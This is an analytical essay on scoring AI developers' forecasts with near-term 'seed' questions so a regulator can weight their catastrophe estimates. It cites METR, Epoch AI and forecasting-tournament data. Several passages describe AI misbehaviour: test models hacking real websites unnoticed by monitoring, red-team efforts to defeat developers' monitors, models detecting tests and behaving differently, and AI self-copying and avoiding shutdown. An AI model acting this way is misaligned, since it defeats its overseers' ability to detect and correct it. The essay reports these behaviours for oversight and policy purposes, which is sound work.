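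Changes in panellists' forecasts don't have this problem. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and the eighth survey, the average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Events had evidently exceeded their expectations, though not by much. The AI 2025 survey, which had a fixed deadline for every question, also avoids the problem. Results exceeded the median forecast on four of its five benchmarks, but only very slightly on two of those.

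These results don't show whether developers' employees forecast AI better than outsiders do. Epoch AI compared participants by their timelines, not their employers. LEAP's second survey included 57 industry professionals among its 277 experts, a category much broader than the staff of a few leading companies. Employees might do better because they see unreleased models, or worse because they have a stake in the answer. A regulator would have to collect its own data. The 16 people Anthropic surveyed disagreed widely, so the accuracy of a few well-known employees would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the company as a whole.

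### Catastrophe estimates have no track record

Shendruk's objection that extinction percentages have no data behind them applies equally to Anthropic's verbal grades. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't supply the missing data, since a person can be right about how capable models will become and wrong about whether people will keep control of them.

Developers can reply that their estimates rest on claims that outsiders can test. For instance, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times before it caused a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz points to a case where the company's monitoring failed. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review begun after similar trouble at OpenAI.

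This failure is good evidence against trusting the monitoring, and Anthropic was right to become less confident. The models in those runs were not trying to hide, so there is more reason to worry that a model that did try might succeed. But the incidents don't show how often such a model would arise or how much damage it could do, so they don't establish what the probability of catastrophe should have been. Two developers could accept every fact about the incidents and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

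## Which near-term questions about AI could serve as seeds?

Questions about what AI can do are the most practical seeds, because outsiders can measure the answers within months. Questions about failures of control are more closely related to catastrophic risk, but developers hold most of the evidence needed to settle them. Answers to both kinds of question also tend to be correlated, so thirty seeds may provide only as much information about a developer's accuracy as a few independent ones.

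### What a seed has to do

A seed should be relevant to the target question and uncertain for everyone who answers it. A neutral source has to settle the answer before the regulator must decide. The people answering should have little control over the outcome. A seed also shouldn't be a near copy of another seed.

A Delft study of Dutch flood defences used seeds that were closely relevant to its target question. Its 17 experts estimated the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water stands more than 3.5 metres above a baseline. For the seeds, they estimated the same ratio at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. But many of the seeds were near copies of one another. Each measuring station supplied several measurements, and each expert gave a single set of quantiles for all of them. When Cooke and Goossens compared these experts with those in other studies, they counted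 the 47 seeds as 10.

A study of space debris failed because the experts knew too little about the seeds. The target was the amount of debris over the next ten years, and the seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces that had entered orbit in individual years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers looked almost random. The performance-weighted distribution still got a calibration score of 0.78, partly because the analysts chose the effective number of seeds that made it look best, a practice they have since dropped. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the seeds were suitable.

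Experts can also score well on questions that a simple rule answers equally well. In a study of option trading, experts estimated the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Cooke and Goossens call the experts' performance excellent, but the experts predicted the price no better than the historical average did. A regulator should score a simple trend line alongside the developers to see whether the developers know anything that the trend line doesn't capture.

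The table gives a sample question of each kind. The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests AI models.

| Subject | Sample question | Who settles it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | On 30 June 2027, how long are the software tasks that the best public model completes half the time? | METR | The best models have nearly outgrown the tests |
| Capability index | What is the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 30 June 2027? | Epoch AI | Weak link to loss of control |
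| Research speed-up | How many times faster did Anthropic's models improve in 2027 than before October 2025? | METR | Outsiders can't check the answer |
| Hacking | In what share of attempts will the best model take over a named simulated network? | AI Security Institute | The answer may jump from 0% to 100% |
| Biology | How many more novices complete a laboratory task with AI's help than without it? | An outside laboratory | Slow and expensive |
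| Alignment | What share of planted forbidden actions will get past a developer's monitoring? | METR | Models may recognise tests |
| Incidents | How many serious incidents will developers disclose by 30 June 2027? | The regulator, from public disclosures | The count depends on who looks |

### Benchmarks and time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end-of-year record was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

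Her forecast has the form a seed needs, but the measurement is too imprecise to score it well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, extending well below her 20th percentile and well above her 80th. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A regulator could use METR's published figure as the answer, but much of the score would then depend on luck in the measurement.

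METR has since extended its tests. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that measurement is getting harder. New tasks can change a model's result even when the model stays the same, so a question about time horizons has to name the version of the test.

The unit can also mislead forecasters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who misjudged the second step may know a lot about AI without knowing how difficulty varies along this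 scale.

Some of METR's newer tasks would make more relevant seeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Companies can't hand AI research over to AI unless it can do this sort of work. Developers could forecast what share of such designs METR's staff will find useful six months from now. However, the answer would rest on the opinions of a few people.

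### Pretraining loss and capability indices

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It amounts to giving the model a logarithmic score for its prediction of each token (a word or part of one) and averaging the scores. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.7 to 50%.

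In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and accepted that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Forecasts of the loss made in January 2026 would have been an excellent test, because anyone who extended the old trend would have underestimated the annual fall by a factor of about seven.

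The sharp bend may be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the measurement. The post presents this as doubtful but possible.

Anthropic replied with its own curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but noted that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures that show how much this omission matters. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

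| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest index score.

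Losses from different companies' models aren't comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. A fair seed question would be how much one company's loss will change on a fixed text that an outsider keeps secret.

Index questions are easier to run because Epoch AI calculates the scores itself. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Whoever writes the question has to specify which version of the index it uses, because o3 scores about 147 on Epoch AI's version and 149 on Anthropic's. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about seven weeks of progress.

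Loss and index scores are only loosely related to catastrophe. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer could therefore forecast the loss perfectly without knowing what the model will be able to do.

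### How much AI speeds up research

How much AI speeds up its own development is much closer to the target, because the step in question is handing AI research over to AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

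The recent speedup in AI progress makes a poor seed because its measured size depends heavily on the calculation. METR's main calculation found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Suppose developer A had forecast quantiles of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8, and developer C had forecast 1.5, 2.0 and 2.6. If the regulator uses 1.9, A's range is too low and C's contains the answer. If it uses 1.4, A's median is correct and C's range is too high. The regulator would have to choose the calculation before seeing any forecasts, and other defensible choices gave METR factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

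The wording leaves even more room for confusion, because a question about "AI's speed-up" could refer to several different quantities. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research, and progress also depends on computing power and data. METR's factor of two covers every cause of faster progress, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

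Redaction can also make an answer look more certain than it is, however well the question is worded. In August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report, in which the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A regulator with only the public report would have settled the question of whether the speed-up exceeded two with more confidence than Anthropic had.

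A committee of the British parliament later asked about the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report, but her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. If a question settled by this assessment served as a seed, a rival could lose influence because of evidence that only Anthropic and METR had seen. A regulator with the legal power to read everything could check the answer, but the rival still couldn't.

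### Outside tests of hacking, biology and alignment

Hacking tests have clear results, since a model either takes over a simulated network or fails to. Participants in the AI 2025 survey misjudged the hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points, more than any other benchmark scored as a percentage, so such questions may separate good forecasters from bad ones. But the success rate may jump from zero to 100% between one model and its successor. Asking how long the best model will need to take over a network, or how many of a dozen increasingly difficult networks it will take over, would measure partial progress.

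The most useful biology question is whether AI lets untrained people do laboratory work that they otherwise couldn't. An outside laboratory could give AI to a random half of its volunteers and compare the two groups. The trial would take months, so developers may have replaced the models before the results appear. Written biology tests are faster but measure knowledge, which is of limited use to someone who can't handle the equipment. The laboratory might also have to keep an alarming result secret, leaving the regulator with a seed it couldn't publish.

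Alignment tests bear more directly on loss of control than hacking and biology tests do, because they concern what AI might do against its developer's wishes, while the others mostly concern what people could do with AI. Anthropic's case that its risk is low relies partly on its monitoring, and METR has tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers could forecast how many of 200 planted attempts at a forbidden action their monitoring will miss in the next such exercise. The result would depend on how hard the testers try, so the regulator should fix the testers' time and budget in advance.

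How often a model will misbehave unprompted is harder to forecast, because the model may detect that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and the main current ways of checking alignment to get worse. If the share of tests in which models misbehave falls from 4% to 1%, the models may have become safer or they may have become better at detecting tests. A developer that forecast 1% gets full credit either way, so this flaw favours optimists.

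### Counts of incidents

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but someone has to find and report them. Anthropic had counted no incidents of models hacking real websites until it reviewed old test runs and found three. A developer that never looked would still report zero, and a forecast of few incidents would appear correct.

The regulator would also need rules for counting. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters could count as one incident, 11 months of failure, or 133 million unfiltered chats. A case involving two companies, such as the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident that METR investigated, could count once or twice.

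An outside reviewer could instead check a random sample of each company's records, which would stop companies from lowering the count by not looking. At the rate Anthropic found (three incidents in about 141,000 runs), a sample of 100,000 runs would contain about two incidents on average and have a 12% chance of containing none. So the samples would have to be very large, or the question would have to cover milder, more common failures.

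Developers don't control the figures on cybercrime losses, which the FBI publishes. But the FBI's total includes every kind of online crime, so a developer who knew about fraud but nothing about AI could forecast it well.

### Why thirty seeds may be worth two

Many of these answers have a common cause. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A forecaster who failed to expect those models would have guessed too low on both questions because of a single mistake.

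Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the forecaster's errors on every pair of questions have the same correlation ρ, then n seeds carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but a correlation of ρ between them makes the result 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large.

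| Correlation between seeds | Independent seeds that 30 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a million seeds would be worth no more than two.

Results on seed questions can be hard to interpret. In a Delft study of how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equally weighted medians, and the calibration score was 0.001. If the seeds were independent and the medians accurate, the chance of so many high values would be less than 0.1%. But if one shared cause had raised all the values, the same result could easily have happened by chance.

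The regulator can allow for correlation by using a smaller N in the calibration formula, as Cooke and Goossens did for the flood study. But this can make the test too weak to exclude a poorly calibrated developer. Developer B's 90% ranges missed six of ten true values, and its calibration score was 0.002. If the ten seeds were counted as only two, the same results would give B a score of 0.39, well above the cut-off of 0.05. With its high information score, B would then get 39% of the weight, more than either A or C, and the combined probability of catastrophe would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%.

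Spreading the questions across subjects helps. Suppose the regulator asks five questions on each of six subjects, with a correlation of 0.5 within each subject and none between subjects. The 30 seeds then provide as much information as 10 independent ones. A correlation of only 0.2 between subjects would reduce that to 3.75, and faster AI progress in general could easily cause a correlation that large.

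Developers could also forecast the gap between two companies' index scores instead of the scores themselves, or how often the first model to pass a stated index score will evade monitoring. A general speed-up in AI progress would affect these answers less, so a forecaster's errors would be more likely to be independent of each other.

### What developers already know

A question doesn't test someone's forecasting if they already know the answer. Anthropic's published loss curve includes three models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored much higher on Anthropic's index than the company's best public model. Anthropic's staff may be able to look up the company's next score when outsiders have to forecast it. They also help decide when to release the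 model, which gives them some control over the answer.

Private data affect the research question too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Greenblatt may simply have had less information, so a regulator would learn little about their judgment by comparing him with Anthropic's staff.

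Better information still justifies giving a developer more weight if it also helps answer the target question. A developer that has watched its unreleased models evade monitoring may know something important about the risk of catastrophe, while one that has seen an unreleased benchmark score has learned something much less useful but would gain just as much weight.

Asking developers about their rivals' models removes most of this advantage. With three developers and ten questions about each one's models, each developer would answer 20 questions, but any two would have only ten in common. Developer B could score better than developer A just because A's models are easier to predict than B's. The questions would also test how well a company forecasts without inside information, which it does have when judging the risk of its own next step.

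The regulator could also keep the tests secret instead of the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could run new tests on such models after the developers had submitted their forecasts. Developers' staff would know their own model but not the tasks, so they would have to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, which the decision about the next step also requires.

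Developers could submit some forecasts before a model exists. Anthropic has already given METR its forecasts of a future model's measurements. If it gave such forecasts to the regulator as quantiles before training began, nobody would know the answers yet, and the regulator could score them without publishing the figures.

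## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to catastrophe estimates?

Experts who do well on seed questions probably also do well on similar questions a year later, and in one field specialists were still accurate 25 years ahead. But nobody has shown that accurate forecasters give better estimates of catastrophe. In the largest study so far, people's accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to how high their risk estimates were.

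The argument for transfer has four premises:

1. Scores on seed questions measure a real quality of the forecaster, not just luck.
2. Forecasters keep this quality over time.
3. The quality also helps with events that are much rarer and further in the future.
4. Estimating the chance of catastrophe requires the knowledge that the seeds test.

### Do good scores last?

The shuffling test by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi is good evidence that the differences between experts' scores aren't just luck. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke adds that Shi-Woei Lin and Vicki Bier found an "expert effect" in calibration scores, which suggests the same.

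Cooke says that people ask him in virtually every study whether seeds can represent the target questions. He replies by asking whether they would give equal weight on the targets to two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other massively overconfident. Most people presumably wouldn't. Cooke calls the claim that seeds can't represent targets a "bald assumption", and he is right that critics need evidence for it, but the intuition he appeals to isn't evidence that seeds can represent targets.

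Cooke and Goossens advise against using general-knowledge or "almanac" questions, such as the lengths of rivers, as seeds. They cite a 1988 paper by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs as evidence that skill at giving ranges for such questions doesn't carry over to an expert's own field. Good calibration therefore seems to be specific to a subject rather than a general habit of choosing sensible ranges. A regulator would have to decide whether benchmark scores and loss of control over AI count as the same subject.

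The study of office rents is the best direct test of transfer in the Delft database. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave quantiles for 16 seeds, which were quarterly rent indices for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. The targets were the rents of 15 properties that the investment firm managed. A year later, the analysts obtained the actual rents and could check the estimates for the targets too.

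| Expert | Calibration score on the seeds | Information score on the seeds | Information score on seeds and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The first portfolio manager received all the weight when Cooke and Goossens scored the seeds alone. One expert again received all the weight when they scored the seeds and targets together, and the information score indicates that it was the same manager. The calibration score rose from 0.33 to 0.82. Because the second test was longer, the score would have fallen to about 0.08 if the manager had made errors of the same kind and frequency on the targets as on the seeds. The score of the equally weighted distribution fell from 0.06 to 0.005,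 roughly what we would expect if its errors on the targets had matched those on the seeds.

In this study, the seed questions identified the right expert. But there were only five experts, and the seed and target questions were all about Dutch office rents over about a year. The result supports using forecasts of one AI benchmark to judge forecasts of another, but it provides little evidence about whether they can be used to judge forecasts of catastrophe.

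Companies may also change faster than people. Cooke and Goossens list as an open question whether an expert's skill persists over time or depends on things like training and seniority. A developer's forecasts depend on who works there that year and the models and data available to them, so a good record from 2026 might mainly reflect the skill of a few people who have since left.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

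Few forecasts are both precise enough and old enough for us to test whether skill extends to distant events. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many past forecasts are too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still reliably measures the quantity it predicted.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rare set of usable forecasts. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and estimated the chance that various countries' borders would change. The paper compares people who specialised in each topic with well-educated generalists.

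*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up commentary, measured how well each group distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
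| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The proliferation specialists were almost as accurate over 25 years as over five. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a 71% to 75% chance of doing so. The generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also did better when Tetlock and colleagues counted only these three countries and Iran, so their advantage did not come only from ruling out unlikely countries such as Sweden. On border changes, specialists had no advantage over any time span.

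The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that nuclear proliferation and border changes differ in "causal regularity". Building a bomb requires a few well-understood things, such as the technology and a government that wants one, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many different local reasons. If losing control of AI also requires a few identifiable steps, developers that know those steps well might forecast it well even decades ahead. If it could happen in many unrelated ways, knowledge of AI might help no more than specialist knowledge helped with borders.

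The study provides evidence that accuracy carries over to longer periods, but not that it carries over to rarer events. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought the chance was 1% had to round it to zero. About 65% of answers were zero. The results therefore can't show whether someone who is good at telling 20% from 70% can also tell 0.1% from 1%.

### From bombs to nuclear war

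The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a task that resembles the regulator's problem more closely. Questions about nuclear proliferation correspond to the seed questions, and the question about nuclear war corresponds to the catastrophe estimate.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
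| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war has broken out, so the specialists, who gave lower forecasts, have better scores so far. But if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that an unexpected disaster will discredit the top forecasters whenever they dismissed the risk more than other people did.

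The two groups gave almost the same estimates for the longer periods, so it makes little difference which group a policymaker trusts about the risk of nuclear war by 2097, even though the specialists were clearly more accurate on proliferation.

Individuals' forecasts of nuclear proliferation were also almost unrelated to their forecasts of nuclear war, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. The sample had only 34 people, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the fourth premise, because forecasts of AI capabilities may be just as weakly related to forecasts of catastrophe.

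### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to test for transfer. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates for 2100:

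| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that estimates of AI risk depend partly on general pessimism, which questions about AI wouldn't test. These participants may still have had a good reason for their high estimates, such as a belief that governments handle all crises badly.

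By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
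| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour their forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but they weren't, since faster progress than expected would raise all the scores. If the forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1.

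These results also test whether accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. The superforecasters' excellent records came from other short-range questions, mostly about world events. A regulator that weighted AI forecasts by those records would have given more weight to the less accurate group.

On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

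Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is a problem for weighting people by accuracy, because the trend rule would have earned at least as much weight as the typical expert, even though it provides no estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

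The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy gives limited evidence so far about whose risk estimates are most credible. The AI 2025 survey similarly found little difference in accuracy between people with short and long timelines.

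### What a correlation near zero can show

Noisy measurements make correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between people. It can be estimated by giving everyone a second, equally good test and correlating the two sets of scores. The expected correlation is then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

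Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and risk estimates is 0.5, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the risk estimates are perfectly reliable. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.3 = 0.27.

Risk estimates aren't perfectly reliable either, because they depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which wording changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. If the participants' estimates had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.19.

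With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples. The researchers would probably have detected a correlation that appeared as 0.27. But a true correlation of 0.2 would have appeared as 0.11 or less, which they couldn't have distinguished from zero. The result is good evidence against a strong link between general accuracy and risk estimates, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

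It also provides little information about accuracy on AI in particular. If 38 questions give a reliability of 0.3, the four AI questions in the table would give only about 0.04. A true correlation of 0.5 between accuracy on AI and estimates of AI risk would then appear as 0.10. With 152 questions, four times the original 38, the reliability would rise to 0.63 and the correlation would appear as 0.40.

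Even a perfectly measured correlation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their catastrophe estimates wouldn't settle whether accuracy carries over, because it only shows whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 2%. The forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions all say about 2%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and the other half say 40%. Accuracy carries over perfectly in this case, but the correlation is zero on a logarithmic scale, because 0.1% and 40% are equally far from 2% and the two groups have the same average estimate.

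A better check would be whether accurate forecasters' catastrophe estimates agree more closely than those of inaccurate forecasters. If they don't, at least some accurate forecasters must be badly wrong about catastrophe despite their good records. Closer agreement could mean that the accurate forecasters are right or that they share a mistake.

The same problem affects another of the tournament's findings. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This may be because thoughtful people worry less, or these participants may have predicted well because their own views were typical, since people often assume that others think as they do.

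A correlation near zero means that performance weights wouldn't push the regulator's combined estimate consistently up or down, though they would still change it in each case. In the example of the three developers, excluding B raised the estimate from 2.0% to 3.1%. If accuracy on the seeds were unrelated to accuracy about catastrophe, that increase would depend only on which developer happened to do badly on the seeds.

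### Looking for questions that divide the two sides

The correlations may be near zero because participants gave similar forecasts on the near-term questions. The tournament's researchers found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. Similar forecasts get similar scores, so questions like these could not have shown which group was right.

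This suggests that the regulator could also use seed questions to ask what each answer implies about catastrophe, rather than which developer forecasts well. In Bayesian reasoning, an answer favours one view over another only if it was more probable under the first view than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the regulator considers developer B's view (a 0.1% chance of catastrophe) and developer C's (5%) equally credible, so its own estimate is 2.55%. It asks whether, by the end of 2027, outside testers will find a model that can switch off its developer's monitoring. B's view implies a 10% chance of this, and C's implies 40%.

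| What happens | Evidence | Regulator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find such a model | 4 to 1 for C's view | 4.0% |
| Testers don't find one | 1.5 to 1 for B's view | 2.1% |

If both views had implied 70%, neither answer would have changed the estimate. A seed question on which the developers agree doesn't help to choose between them under the Bayesian approach, but it still counts towards their scores under the classical model because it helps to show whether each is well calibrated.

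Tournament questions that close in 2030 vary in how well they can distinguish the superforecasters' views from the domain experts'. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). On another question, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the answer will do little to distinguish them.

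Developers' answers to a seed question also have to differ because the developers disagree about catastrophe. Two developers may disagree about next year's benchmark scores only because one has better data on its own models. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends choosing early-warning indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other. However, nobody can measure how strongly an indicator correlates with catastrophe, so the regulator has to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe would happen.

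Cooke and Goossens explain that a full Bayesian analysis would require the analyst to state a joint probability distribution for the targets, the seeds and everything the experts might say about both. They add that a group of rational individuals is not a rational individual, so there may be no single set of beliefs to start from. A regulator could use its own beliefs, but it would have to decide how credible each developer was before seeing any results, which conflicts with Cooke and Goossens's fairness condition against prejudging experts. The classical model avoids this problem by assuming that accuracy on the seeds carries over to the targets.

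### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find near-term questions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results. Eleven participants were "concerned", all of them experts on the subject, and eleven were "skeptical", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

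A concerned group and a skeptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

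The groups then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Since the participants chose this question from many candidates, an ordinary seed question would probably narrow the gap less.

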